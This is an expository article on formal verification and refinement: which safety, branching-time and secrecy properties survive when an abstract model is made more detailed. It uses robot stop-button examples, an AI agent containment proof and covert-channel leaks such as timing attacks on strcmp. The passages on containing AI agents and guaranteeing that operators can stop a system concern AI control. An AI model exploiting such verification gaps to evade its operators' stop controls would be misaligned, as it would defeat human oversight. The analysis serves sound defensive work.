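# Safety properties that hold in abstract models but fail after refinement

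## Abstract models, refinement and when a proof carries over

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. The proof is almost always about an abstract model rather than the running system. This model is a simplified mathematical description that leaves out most of what the machine, its surroundings and its users do. Engineers then apply the result to a more detailed description or to the running machine. Whether the guarantee still holds there depends on conditions that computer scientists worked out for ordinary programs decades ago, and that researchers now have to check for AI systems.

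*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof about a small software framework through which a language model acts on the world. It proves that the framework lets no forbidden action through, whatever the language model outputs. The proof covers only effects that pass through the modelled interface. If a bug in the operating system lets an effect reach the world by another route, the guarantee can fail in the real system even though the proof is correct.

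### Transition systems, traces and properties

The usual abstract model is a transition system. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) defines a transition system as a triple (S, I, R): a set S of states, a set I of possible starting states, and a relation R that lists the steps allowed between states. Several steps may leave the same state, and the model does not specify which one the system takes, so a proof has to cover them all.

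Most of the detail in a state is irrelevant to the requirement, so Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, label each state with the observable facts that hold in it. A run begins in a starting state and follows allowed steps, and its trace is the sequence of labels along the way. For two traffic lights that switch together at a crossing, a trace is {red1, green2}, {green1, red2}, {red1, green2} and so on forever. A system that halts is treated as repeating its last state. Because labels deliberately leave out detail, different systems can have the same traces. Baier and Katoen give the example of two vending machines. One takes the coin and then picks soda or beer. The other has a button for each drink and blocks one button after taking the coin. If the only observable facts are payment, soda and beer, the two machines have exactly the same traces.

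A trace property is a requirement that one can check on each run separately. Formally, it is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies P when all its traces are in P.

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the requirements on programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Lamport later described them as generalisations of what Robert Floyd had proved in 1967 about programs that run once and finish, namely that the program can stop only with a right answer and that it does stop. At the crossing, "the lights are never both green" is a safety property, and "the first light turns green again and again" is a liveness property.

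*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the exact definitions of safety and liveness. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies it. An observer can therefore detect a safety violation at a specific point in a run, but can never establish a liveness violation from a finite prefix. Alpern and Schneider also showed that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

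The technical meaning of "safety property" has little to do with harm. "The log file never grows past ten megabytes" is a safety property, but "the ambulance eventually arrives" is not.

The simplest safety properties are invariants, conditions that hold in every state the system can reach. If the number of states is finite, a program can check an invariant by visiting every reachable state. If it finds a state that violates the invariant, the path to that state is a counterexample that an engineer can read.

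### Grouping states

Visiting every state soon becomes infeasible. One circuit that Clarke and colleagues wanted to verify had more than 10^1300 reachable states, so they grouped states together and searched the groups.

*The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives the example of a counter that goes up or down by one at each step. Its states are the infinitely many integers, which an abstract model can group into three states: Negative, Zero and Positive. The model has a step from one abstract state to another whenever some number in the first can step to some number in the second. Negative therefore leads only to itself or to Zero, which makes it easy to check that the counter never gets from negative to positive without passing through zero.

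The three-state model also permits runs that the counter cannot perform. Positive may step to Zero at any time, although a counter at 500 needs 500 steps to get there. A model that allows everything the detailed system can do, and possibly more, is an over-approximation. If no run of the model violates a requirement that forbids something, no run of the counter does either. If a run of the model does violate the requirement, the counter may still satisfy it, because the counter may be unable to perform that run. A violating run that the counter cannot perform is a spurious counterexample, and a standard loop removes it by splitting the groups more finely.

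Clarke and colleagues applied grouping to a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which their tools could not check directly. They grouped numbers by their remainder on division by m, and verified that the output always has the right remainder for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32 in turn. No two of these share a factor and their product is 110,880, which is more than 2^16, so the five remainders determine the output. All the checks took a little under half an hour on a workstation of the day. However, they noticed that a multiplier that always reported an overflow would also have met their requirement. They ruled this out with a different grouping, by the number of bits needed to write each number.

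### The preservation theorem

Traces(M) is the set of traces of an abstract model M. Traces(D) is the set of traces of a detailed system D with the added detail hidden, so that both sets use the same observable facts. D is a refinement of M when every trace in Traces(D) is also in Traces(M), written Traces(D) ⊆ Traces(M).

*Theorem.* If D is a refinement of M, and M satisfies a trace property P, then D satisfies P.

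*Proof.* Since M satisfies P, we have Traces(M) ⊆ P by definition. We also have Traces(D) ⊆ Traces(M), so Traces(D) ⊆ P, which means D satisfies P.

Baier and Katoen also prove the converse, that if every trace property of M carries over to D, then D refines M. Let P be the property Traces(M). M satisfies P trivially, so D must satisfy it too, which means that Traces(D) ⊆ Traces(M). Refinement is therefore necessary for all trace properties to carry over. An individual property Q can hold for D without refinement, since the traces of D may lie inside Q without lying inside Traces(M), but Q then needs its own proof for D.

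Because the proof is so short, all the work is in establishing its premise. When the abstract model is built by grouping states, the premise holds automatically, because every path of the original program maps step by step onto a path of the grouped one, as Clarke and colleagues show. In other settings, the usual tool is a simulation relation, which matches detailed states to abstract states so that every detailed step has an abstract counterpart. *Forward and Backward Simulations* describes the main kinds.

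### A robot, its brakes and a ramp

Suppose a mobile robot works in a building with a staff area that it must never enter. The abstract model has two states, Moving and Stopped. The robot starts in Stopped, and at each step it can switch states or stay in the same one. The observable facts are "moving", "stopped" and "in the staff area", but "in the staff area" is false in both states. Every trace is therefore a sequence of "moving" and "stopped", so the safety property "never in the staff area" holds.

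An engineer now adds the brakes to the model by splitting the moving state into "brakes work" and "brakes failed". While the brakes work, the robot can keep driving, stop, or lose its brakes. Once they have failed, it can only keep driving through the public corridors. If the state of the brakes is ignored, every run is a sequence of moving and stopped that the two-state model already allowed. The more detailed model is therefore a refinement, and the guarantee still holds even though the robot can now become unable to stop. The claim that an operator can always stop the robot is a branching-time property, which concerns the futures that remain possible at each moment, and refinement may not preserve it.

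The engineer then learns of a ramp. If the brakes fail, the robot can slide down it and through the door of the staff area. The new description includes the trace "stopped, moving, moving, in the staff area", which no run of the two-state model produces. The new description is therefore not a refinement of that model, and the theorem does not apply. The guarantee is also false here, but that is a separate finding. If the ramp had ended in a loading bay instead, and the engineer had counted "in the loading bay" as an observable fact, the theorem would still not apply, even though the robot would stay out of the staff area.

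The original proof was correct. However, "moving" meant moving within the area where the robot is supposed to be, which is an assumption about the building that the two-state model could not express.

The engineer added detail both times, but the result was a refinement only in the case of the brakes. The word "refinement" is misleading because, in ordinary speech, refining a description means adding detail to it. A formal refinement may add states, but it adds no observable behaviour and often removes some. In an example from Baier and Katoen, two processes compete for a resource that only one may use at a time, and when both are waiting, either may go next. They delete the step that lets the second process go ahead of the first. The original model already had all the remaining traces, so the rule that the two processes never use the resource at the same time needs no new proof.

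The details that engineers meet in practice, such as worn brakes, late messages and rounding errors, tend to let a system do things that its model did not. Even splitting one step into two can have this effect. Lamport modelled the instruction "add one to s" as a single step and remarked that a real machine would first compute the new value and then store it. The split makes no essential difference in that program, because no other process writes to s. If another process did, its update could occur between the two steps and be overwritten, which cannot happen in the one-step model.

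Specialists also define refinement differently. Piribauer and Zschuppe require each step of the abstract model to come from some step of the refined one, and point out that another group's definition lets a refinement drop steps freely. It is worth checking which definition a paper uses before relying on its theorem.

Anyone who wants to carry a guarantee from a model down to a system therefore has to ask:

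1. Is the property of a kind that refinement preserves? "Never in the staff area" is. "An operator can always stop the robot" is not, and neither in general is secrecy, which is a hyperproperty: a requirement on the whole set of runs that no single run can settle.
2. Is the detailed system really a refinement of the model? This calls for a proof that no detail has let in new observable behaviour.
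3. Does the most detailed model still match the world? A refinement proof relates one description to another, and the building may have a ramp that appears in neither.

If an engineer has included the ramp in the detailed model, the attempt to prove refinement fails and exposes the problem. Otherwise, every proof succeeds, and the ramp is discovered only when someone inspects the building or the robot rolls down it.

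### From stepwise refinement to AI agents

Refinement began as a way to write programs. Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth taught programmers to start from a specification and turn it into code in small steps, each of which keeps the program correct. Many steps were too intricate to check by eye, and *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (Back, 1980) supplied a formal system for proving that such steps preserve correctness. Back treats correct refinement as a transitive relation between program versions, so if each version correctly refines the one before it, the last correctly refines the specification.

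*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) uses one language for specifications and programs, in which Q refines P if Q satisfies every specification that P satisfies. In one example, a program P may halve a number if it is even and may divide it by three if it is a multiple of three. Given 6, P can return 3 or 2. The refinement Q halves every even number and divides all others by three, rounding down, so it always returns 3 for 6. P guarantees nothing for 7, and Q returns 2. This new behaviour is allowed because P met no specification that covered 7, so anyone relying on this kind of refinement has to check which inputs the specification covered. The calculus also contains specifications that no program can meet, which Morgan and colleagues call miracles. The most extreme miracle must end in a state where a contradiction holds, and it refines every program. A refinement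 proof can therefore succeed because no program can meet the final specification.

Model checking, the automatic search of a transition system for violations, started from the opposite end, with an existing program for which a smaller abstract model had to be found. Clarke and colleagues showed in 1994 how to build such a model from the program text without constructing the full transition system. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* follows their framework and automatically extracts from the program the information needed to group its states.

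Both traditions had an advantage that work on AI mostly lacks. A programmer who refines step by step controls what each step adds, and a tool that groups states works from the program text. A trained neural network is not built through correctness-preserving steps, and no text lists everything that can happen in a hospital corridor or that a user can do. One response is to learn the abstract model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn models of their surroundings that can be formally analysed, and cites methods for measuring such a model's error. For the theorem to apply, however, the abstract model must stand in a definite relation to the concrete one, and a small error does not guarantee this. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) stresses this requirement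 and describes how to write the measured error into the model as extra permitted behaviour. If the error bound is correct, this turns the approximation back into an over-approximation.

The agent is harder to model than its surroundings. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines safety for an AI agent as the invariant that every state the agent can reach, under any policy it might generate for itself, is safe. For agents whose policies are open-ended, checking this directly may be intractable, or possible only in a vacuous sense. Moon and Varshney avoid this difficulty by not modelling the agent. In their proof, the AI is a box that may emit any action of the permitted types at any moment, which over-approximates every AI that one could plug in. The guarantee therefore covers only requirements on actions and their recorded effects, which do not include whether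 the AI tells its user the truth.

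## Whether the system can be stopped, and whether it makes progress

The robot with failing brakes still kept out of the staff area, but it could no longer always stop. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express both the trace property of staying out of the staff area and the branching-time property of always being able to stop.

In CTL, every statement about the future starts with two symbols. The first is ∀ ("on every run from here") or ∃ ("on some run from here"). The second is X ("in the next state"), F ("in some state, now or later") or G ("in every state from now on"). "Never in the staff area" is ∀G ¬staff, where ¬ means "not". "The robot can always come to a stop" is

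∀G ∃F stopped,

which means that from every state the robot can reach, at least one run leads to a stopped state.

The two-state model satisfies this formula because Moving has a step to Stopped. After the engineer splits Moving, the state "brakes failed" has no path to Stopped, so the formula is false. Yet the two models have the same traces. Both start in Stopped and can then produce any sequence of "moving" and "stopped", since the split model can produce them all with its brakes intact. Any trace property therefore holds for both models or for neither, so none is equivalent to ∀G ∃F stopped. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, notes that linear-time logic, which describes runs one at a time, likewise has no formula for "always possible".

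### What refinement does to CTL formulas

Piribauer and Zschuppe show that the formula ∃X∃X∃X(x = 0), which states that some sequence of three steps ends at zero, is true in a coarse abstraction of their counter and false in a finer one. The three-state model, for example, has a run that stays in Positive for two steps and then moves to Zero, whatever the counter's actual value. Because an over-approximation adds runs, it makes properties that must hold on every run harder to satisfy and properties that need to hold only on some run easier to satisfy.

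The formulas that survive are those of ACTL, the part of CTL without ∃. If an ACTL formula holds in an abstraction made by grouping states, it holds in the underlying system. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* gives the exact definition of ACTL, which also restricts negation to atomic facts such as "stopped". Without that restriction, formulas could still express ∃ through negation, because "not on every run" means "on some run, not".

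Trace inclusion alone is not enough to preserve ACTL properties. Baier and Katoen's two vending machines have the same traces, but one selects the drink as it takes the coin and the other leaves the choice open. Just after payment, "∀X soda or ∀X beer" is true of the first machine and false of the second. To preserve ACTL, an engineer needs a simulation relation, which grouping states provides automatically.

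Piribauer and Zschuppe investigated whether the truth value of a formula containing ∃ stops changing after enough refinements. They added the operators □ and ◇, where □Φ means that Φ holds in all refinements of the current abstraction and ◇Φ means that it holds in some refinement. If Φ is an ACTL formula, it implies □Φ. This is not true of CTL formulas in general, and they asked which laws still hold for those.

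In the robot example, refinement can change a formula's truth value more than once. The formula ∀G ∃F stopped is true in the two-state model and becomes false when a refinement adds "brakes failed". Suppose the engineer then splits "brakes work" into "serviced" and "overdue". Only an overdue robot can lose its brakes, and a lock at the depot prevents any robot from becoming overdue. No run now reaches "brakes failed", so the formula is true again. Piribauer and Zschuppe prove that such changes can continue forever. They construct an infinite system with CTL formulas for which any finite abstraction can be refined further to make the formula true or to make it false, so a formula that has kept its value through many refinements can still change in a later one.

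Two laws do hold for the abstractions of one fixed system:

- If one refinement makes Φ true for good, no other refinement can make it false for good (◇□Φ → □◇Φ). An engineer can therefore establish two properties permanently in two separate refinements and conclude that the system has both.
- If the abstractions include the system itself, a formula that further refinement can always make true is true of the system (□◇Φ → ◇□Φ).

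The first law fails when the detailed system does not exist yet. Two design teams can then refine the same model in incompatible ways, each making a different state unreachable, so no later refinement can reconcile them. Piribauer and Zschuppe regard their results as partly negative because, in the worst case, CTL formulas satisfy no more laws than arbitrary properties do. More laws may hold for particular systems, but which systems these are is an open question.

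### Who does the stopping

A second weakness of ∀G ∃F stopped as a claim about control is that it holds for a robot that could stop on its own, even if nobody has connected the operator's button.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) therefore treats a system as a game between players. Putting ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ before F or G means that the players in the set A have strategies that guarantee the outcome whatever the others do. A strategy is a rule that chooses a player's next move based on the sequence of states so far. CTL's ∃ is the special case where A contains every player, and ∀ is the case where A is empty. The claim about the operator becomes ∀G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped.

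Alur and colleagues give the example of a protocol that keeps several processors' copies of memory consistent. Its verifiers had expressed freedom from deadlock in CTL, as the requirement that a processor can always eventually read and eventually write. That formula is true even if the processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. The alternating-time version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues call the first kind of possibility "collaborative" and the second "adversarial". An operator who may face an uncooperative system needs the adversarial kind. Why an agent would accept being switched off is a separate question, studied with game-theoretic models.

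The alternating-time version is also preserved more reliably when a component becomes part of a larger system. As Alur and colleagues point out, a component that can force an outcome on its own can still force it within the larger system. An outcome that is merely possible for the component may be impossible for the whole system.

Trace inclusion cannot preserve abilities, because two systems can have the same runs but let their players do different things. In another example from Alur and colleagues, a process controls a variable x and its environment controls y. In one version, the environment chooses y without knowing the process's choice in the same step, while in the other it can make y depend on that choice. Both versions have the same possible runs, but only in the second can the environment keep x and y equal forever. Similarly, the ability to stop a system can depend on whether its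 software commits to its next action before or after it registers the press of a stop button, and a log of runs may not show which.

*Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998), by the same three researchers and Moshe Vardi, introduced a stronger link called alternating simulation. Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, write it out in full. To carry an operator's ability down, match each abstract state w to one or more detailed states w′ with the same label. For every matched pair:

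*For every* move a the operator has in w, *there is* a move a′ the operator has in w′ such that, *for every* move b′ the others have in w′, *there is* a move b the others have in w for which the two resulting states match again.

An operator with a winning strategy in the abstract model can then copy it in the detailed one. Each abstract move has a detailed counterpart, and each detailed reply corresponds to one the strategy already handles. For the robot, suppose pressing the button in Moving leads to Stopped. The state "brakes failed" is labeled "moving" and has to match Moving, but no operator move from there leads to a stopped state. The check fails at that pair of states, so the engineer can see where the operator loses the ability to stop the robot.

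According to *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010), the formulas that alternating simulation preserves may negate only atomic facts, and all their quantifiers must name the same set of players. The formula ∀G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped breaks the second condition, since ∀ stands for the empty set of players. It can fail in the detailed model, which may give the operator extra moves, such as unplugging the receiver for the stop signal, after which the operator can no longer stop the robot. The formula that carries over is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped, which means that an operator who chooses moves carefully can keep the ability to stop the robot. To preserve the original formula, the matching between the two models must also be an ordinary simulation, so that every detailed step, including the operator's own, has an abstract counterpart.

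The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues checks alternating simulation fairly quickly, in time proportional to the square of the number of transitions. But a refinement can fail this check without removing an ability. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) explains that alternating simulation is stricter than a comparison of the traces that players can enforce, although the two coincide for deterministic systems. The definition of a strategy also assumes that the operator sees the whole state. Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide alternating-time formulas in general under partial information.

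### Progress, fairness and deadlock

A robot that never leaves Stopped is a refinement of the two-state model, because the model allows it to stay there forever, so it satisfies every safety property the model satisfies. Similarly, a software framework that blocked every action an AI agent attempted would let no forbidden action through, which is the requirement Moon and Varshney proved for their own framework.

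To exclude the idle robot, the engineer adds a liveness property, such as "every request eventually leads to a delivery". This is a trace property, so refinement preserves it if the abstract model has it, but abstract models rarely do without further assumptions. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) describes a model with two states, before and after someone eats a croissant, and one step between them. Even here, nothing guarantees that anyone eats the croissant unless the engineer assumes progress, roughly that a system does not stand still forever when it could take a step. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) warns that people often make this assumption without acknowledging that their result depends on it.

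With several processes, progress is not enough, because one process can keep moving while another waits forever. Fairness assumptions exclude such runs. Under weak fairness, a step that stays available from some point on must eventually be taken. Strong fairness also requires this of a step that becomes available again and again, even with interruptions. Alur and colleagues model a sender that transmits a message, waits for an acknowledgement, and resends the message if the wrong one arrives. Weak fairness ensures that the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is, keeps giving turns to both the sender and the environment. They still need a strong fairness condition to rule out an environment that returns wrong acknowledgements forever. That condition is an assumption about the communication line, and a permanent fault in the line would violate it.

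Fairness assumptions remove runs from the abstract model, so refinement requires every run of the detailed system to be fair. A step-by-step simulation does not check this, because an unfair run may consist entirely of permitted steps. Suppose the robot's navigation program shares a processor with a higher-priority camera program, and a new image is always waiting. Every step is allowed, but the navigation program never runs, and an observer sees only a delay. A stricter relation, fair simulation, requires each fair run of the detailed system to match a fair run of the model. Someone still has to show that the real scheduler produces only fair runs. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the time to compute fair simulation from the order of n⁶ to n³·m, for n states and m transitions.

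It is therefore worth assuming as little as possible. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems (A Research Agenda)* (2017) considers two programs that most process algebras, a family of formal languages for concurrent systems, treat as equivalent. Without fairness, only one of them guarantees that a variable x eventually reaches 1. Attributing the guarantee to both could lead to dangerous designs. A weaker assumption than fairness, called justness, is often enough. In an example from the 2019 paper, Cataline has one step left to take and all the other steps involve only Alice. Justness requires Cataline's step to happen eventually, because nothing Alice does interferes with it. According to *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, ordinary implementations almost always satisfy the justness properties needed to prove such guarantees, so assuming justness is less risky for the engineer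 than assuming full fairness.

Lamport gives a test for assumptions that are too strong. A fairness condition should not rule out any finite beginning of a run, a requirement known as machine closure. Suppose the engineer adds the assumption "the robot stops again and again" to the split model. No run in which the brakes have failed can satisfy it, so the assumption removes brake failure from the model. Checking for machine closure reveals this mistake, because the assumption rules out finite beginnings in which the brakes fail.

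### Repairs and their costs

The direct repair is to prove the possibility again on the detailed model. Lamport's method is to find a policy that steers the system towards the desired state, and to show that the system could start following it at any moment. For example, suppose each step of a system changes x by one or, when x is 0, may instead change y by one. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, an engineer can use a policy that returns x to 0 and then moves y towards 17. The engineer has to repeat such a proof after each refinement, and common tools offer little help. *Proving What's Possible* (2026), from the formal-methods newsletter Computer Things, explains that Alloy and TLA+ have no built-in operator for possibility. A user can test whether a state is reachable by asserting that it never occurs and looking for a counterexample, but this does not test whether the state is always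 possible.

Another repair is to put more information into the abstract model. A modal transition system has "may" steps, which the detailed system is allowed to take, and "must" steps, which it is required to offer. Every must step is also a may step. In *On the specification of modal systems* (2024), refinement can delete may steps that are not must steps, or turn them into must steps. When the model groups concrete states, a may step typically means that some state in the group has the step, and a must step that every state has it. The robot's step from Moving to Stopped is only a may step, because the robot cannot take it when the brakes have failed. A checker uses may steps for ∀ and must steps for ∃, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". On the two-state model, it now returns "unknown" for whether the robot can stop. Further refinement can turn "unknown" into a definite answer,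 but it never reverses a definite one.

Must steps lose some precision. Suppose that some moving states can stop only by braking and the others only by cutting the motor, and that the model has a separate stopped state for each method. Neither stopped state is reachable from every moving state, so the model has no must step to either, although the robot can always stop. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) solves this by letting a must step lead to a set of states. The paper extends the method to games and preserves all formulas of a logic with arbitrarily nested strategy claims, for both players. The method covers turn-based games but does not apply directly to games in which players move simultaneously.

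The larger problem is that a must step is a claim about every concrete state in a group. An engineer may be able to prove this from a program's text, but for a physical robot it depends on the details that the model omits. An engineer who had never thought about brake failure would have marked the step to Stopped as a must step, and the check would have returned a definite "true".

Bisimulation is stricter still. It requires matching detailed states with abstract ones so that, from each matched pair, every step in either model has a counterpart in the other. It preserves all of CTL, but the abstract model cannot omit anything that affects which future behaviors are possible. The model would need separate Moving states for working and failed brakes from the start, and might end up little smaller than the system.

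The most practical repair for a stop button is usually to replace the ability to stop with a trace property that has a deadline: "whenever the operator presses stop, the robot is stopped within two steps". This is a safety property, so refinement preserves it. The engineer needs a new abstract model in which the press is observable and the robot has to respond. Brake failure then produces the trace "pressed, moving, moving, moving", which the new model forbids, so the split is no longer a refinement. Attempting the refinement proof reveals this problem, which was not visible in the two-state model.

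A robot also meets the deadline if nobody can press its button, for example because the button is jammed or the software locks the operator out. In a later comment on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport makes a similar point about a cash machine, saying that a model is wrong if it makes pushing a button impossible. The engineer therefore has to check separately, on the detailed model, that a press is always possible. If the deadline is in seconds, the model must also always allow time to advance. Otherwise, a run in which the clock stops just short of the deadline counts as compliant even though the robot is still moving.

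## Secrecy and other properties that compare several runs

The log of a single run is enough to check whether a program stopped by its deadline, but not whether it keeps a secret. Suppose a program holds a secret bit, and in one run the secret is 0 and the program prints 0. The log of this run is the same whether or not the program could also have printed 0 with the secret at 1. If it could, an onlooker learns nothing from the output, and if it could not, the onlooker learns the secret.

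*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general definition of such requirements. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the acceptable systems. A system D satisfies a hyperproperty H when its whole set of traces is a member of H, written Traces(D) ∈ H. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under one second is a trace property, but setting the same limit on the mean over all runs is not, because a slow run is then acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

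The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that secret inputs not affect what an outsider sees. Their version covers deterministic systems and requires that deleting the secret commands from a run leave its public part unchanged. Generalised noninterference extends the idea to systems that make unpredictable choices. For any two runs, the system must have a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second, so whatever an outsider sees is compatible with every secret.

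### The refinement paradox

A specification might let a program print 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. If each trace records the secret and the output, the specification allows four traces: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Every secret occurs with every output, so generalised noninterference holds.

A program that prints the secret has the traces (0,0) and (1,1). The specification allows both, so the program refines it and satisfies every trace property that the specification satisfies. But the program reveals the secret, and generalised noninterference fails because no run combines secret 0 with output 1.

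This is the refinement paradox, which Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, traces to a 1988 paper by Jacob on security specifications. Morgan blames the definition of refinement, whereas Roscoe blamed the specification. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes Roscoe's remark that only "a high order of sophistry" could make a process secure if it may behave insecurely.

Clarkson and Schneider showed that the hyperproperties ordinary refinement preserves are the subset-closed ones, meaning that every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. One example is observational determinism, which requires that if two runs start out looking the same to an outsider, they keep looking the same. Refinement preserves it because deleting runs cannot create a pair that violates this requirement. Generalised noninterference requires certain runs to exist, and refinement may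 delete them, just as it may delete the run that makes an ∃ formula true.

Observational determinism also has the practical advantage that two finite pieces of runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that whenever k such pieces suffice, one can run k copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the combination. For secrecy, an engineer gives two copies the same public inputs and different secrets, then proves that their public outputs always agree. The later *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, extends temporal logic with quantifiers over several runs, which CTL lacks.

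A malicious developer can exploit the paradox and still deliver a complete proof. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, specify a login manager with an operation that lists the accounts in any order. Their refinement sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password is below a number the developer controls, and in descending order otherwise. The developer can narrow down the password by repeatedly changing the number and requesting the list. In another example, an operation specified to return "true or false" returns a private key, one bit per call.

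An implementation can also reveal secrets where its specification leaves behavior open. Jaeger and Hardin specify a function that returns the first element of a list, without constraining its result for an empty list. A valid implementation may return a secret in that case.

### Making secrecy survive refinement

One remedy follows Roscoe and forbids specifications that leave publicly visible choices open. If public inputs alone determine the public output, a refinement has no choice left to base on the secret. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach for a simplified model of SAFE, a computer design whose hardware attaches a tag to every word of data. The paper proves noninterference for an abstract machine with built-in secrecy rules, then shows that this machine is refined by a lower-level one, which enforces the rules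 through a cache of tags and a software handler. Both machines are deterministic, so noninterference carries over. The proof does not cover leaks through whether a program terminates, and the model is single-threaded.

To close the leak in the login manager by being deterministic, the specification would have to require a particular order, such as alphabetical, even though nobody needs it. Jaeger and Hardin call this impractical. They add that most of the specification languages they consider cannot express the requirement that a specification be deterministic, and that changing how the program represents its data can reintroduce choices.

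Another remedy leaves choices open but restricts how the system may resolve them. A scheduler is a rule that picks the next step when a model allows several. The leaking program corresponds to a scheduler that picks "print 0" when the secret is 0 and "print 1" when it is 1. A scheduler with no access to the secret has to make the same choice in both cases. If the same scheduler must drive both the specification and the program, and it has no access to the secret, the leaking program no longer counts as a refinement. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) develops comparisons between processes that admit only restricted schedulers. To use such a result, an engineer has to show that the real scheduler has no access to the secret, even indirectly through the timing of other tasks.

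A specification can also fix the probabilities of a choice. In Cock (2012), *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, an attacker guesses a secret bit by flipping a fair coin. A refinement may set the secret to 0, because the specification leaves its value open, but it cannot replace the coin flip with a copy of the secret, because the specification requires a fair coin.

Morgan changes the refinement relation. The program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, and Morgan adds a "shadow" H, the set of values of h consistent with what the attacker has seen. One outcome refines another if v and h are the same and H is the same or larger, so the attacker knows no more about h than before. Suppose h is 0 or 1 and the attacker does not know which. The program "choose v from {0, 1}" leaves H as {0, 1}, but "set v to h" reduces H to the actual value of h, so the second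 program does not refine the first.

Under this definition, the designer must assume a stronger attacker. Suppose a program sets v to h and then overwrites v with 0. An attacker who sees only the final value seems to learn nothing about h. Now add the instruction "choose v from its possible values" at the end. The overwriting no longer makes a difference, so a refinement may remove it. The final choice may then leave v unchanged, and so equal to h. For ordinary refinement steps on visible variables to remain valid, the original program must already have leaked h. Morgan therefore assumes that the attacker remembers every intermediate value of v and sees which instructions run.

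Morgan tested the method on a protocol by Ronald Rivest in which Bob obtains one of Alice's two messages and learns nothing about the other. The specification is a single assignment that gives Bob the chosen message, and a chain of refinement steps turns it into the full protocol. An implementation that sends Bob both messages and then selects one is a valid refinement in the classical sense, but not under the new relation, because Bob could read the other message. Morgan's method covers sequential programs without loops or probabilities. Mantel (2001) had earlier proposed refinement operators that preserve information-flow properties.

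### Threads that see unfinished work

Concurrent programs add another difficulty, because one thread may read a change that another thread is about to undo. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, consider an operating system in which thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, and thread 2 to thread 3, but thread 1 may not send to thread 3 directly. Such a policy can, for example, force all sensitive data through an encryption module. A faulty "send" function first adds one to a counter of attempts, which the receiver can read. It then checks the policy and subtracts one if the message is forbidden. In a proof that treats the whole call as one step, a forbidden message leaves the counter unchanged, but a receiver on another processor can read the counter before the subtraction and learn of the attempt.

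Their method requires every step of the detailed system either to be silent, meaning that it changes nothing any thread can observe, or to have a designated counterpart in the abstract model. The same thread must perform the counterpart, and the visible effect must be the same. The policy then allows both steps or forbids both. Adding one to the counter is visible and has no abstract counterpart, so the proof fails at that line.

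Transparent trace refinement, an earlier method for concurrent systems, does not match threads. It checks only that a visible change in the detailed system corresponds to some visible change in the abstract one. It could therefore accept a forbidden message from thread 1 to thread 3 as the counterpart of a permitted message from thread 2 to thread 3.

Sun and colleagues applied their method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. They found two leaks that earlier work had reported in the single-core version. In one, the sender receives an error when the recipient's queue is full. The recipient can control when that happens, and so can signal to a sender it is not allowed to send information to. The other leak arises because the standard does not require a check that a program owns the communication port it uses. The repaired version checks ownership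 and silently drops messages when the queue is full. They proved that it is secure, but a sender can no longer tell that a message was lost, which some applications may need to know.

The extra work was modest. The aircraft case took four weeks, and the security-specific part of the proof was 48 lines, compared with 848 for the simulation proof. The method does not allow visible choices in the abstract model, and neither do the secrecy proofs for the seL4 operating-system kernel. It also does not cover timing leaks. Sun and colleagues assume that scheduling does not depend on secrets and do not count running time as observable.

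### Running time, caches and speculative execution

Refinement compares traces only after hiding the added detail. If the abstract model has no clock, the comparison ignores running time, so a refinement proof gives no protection against an attacker who measures it. Jaeger and Hardin repair their login manager by requiring the list to depend only on the set of accounts. The developer then makes the program wait 10 or 20 time units depending on the password, and the refinement proof still succeeds.

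An implementation can leak a secret even if its programmer had no malicious intent. Cock measured the running time of strcmp, the standard C function for comparing strings, and found that it depends on how many leading characters of a guess are correct. An attacker can therefore work out a password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 different guesses instead of up to 209 billion, though each must be repeated often enough to average out the noise.

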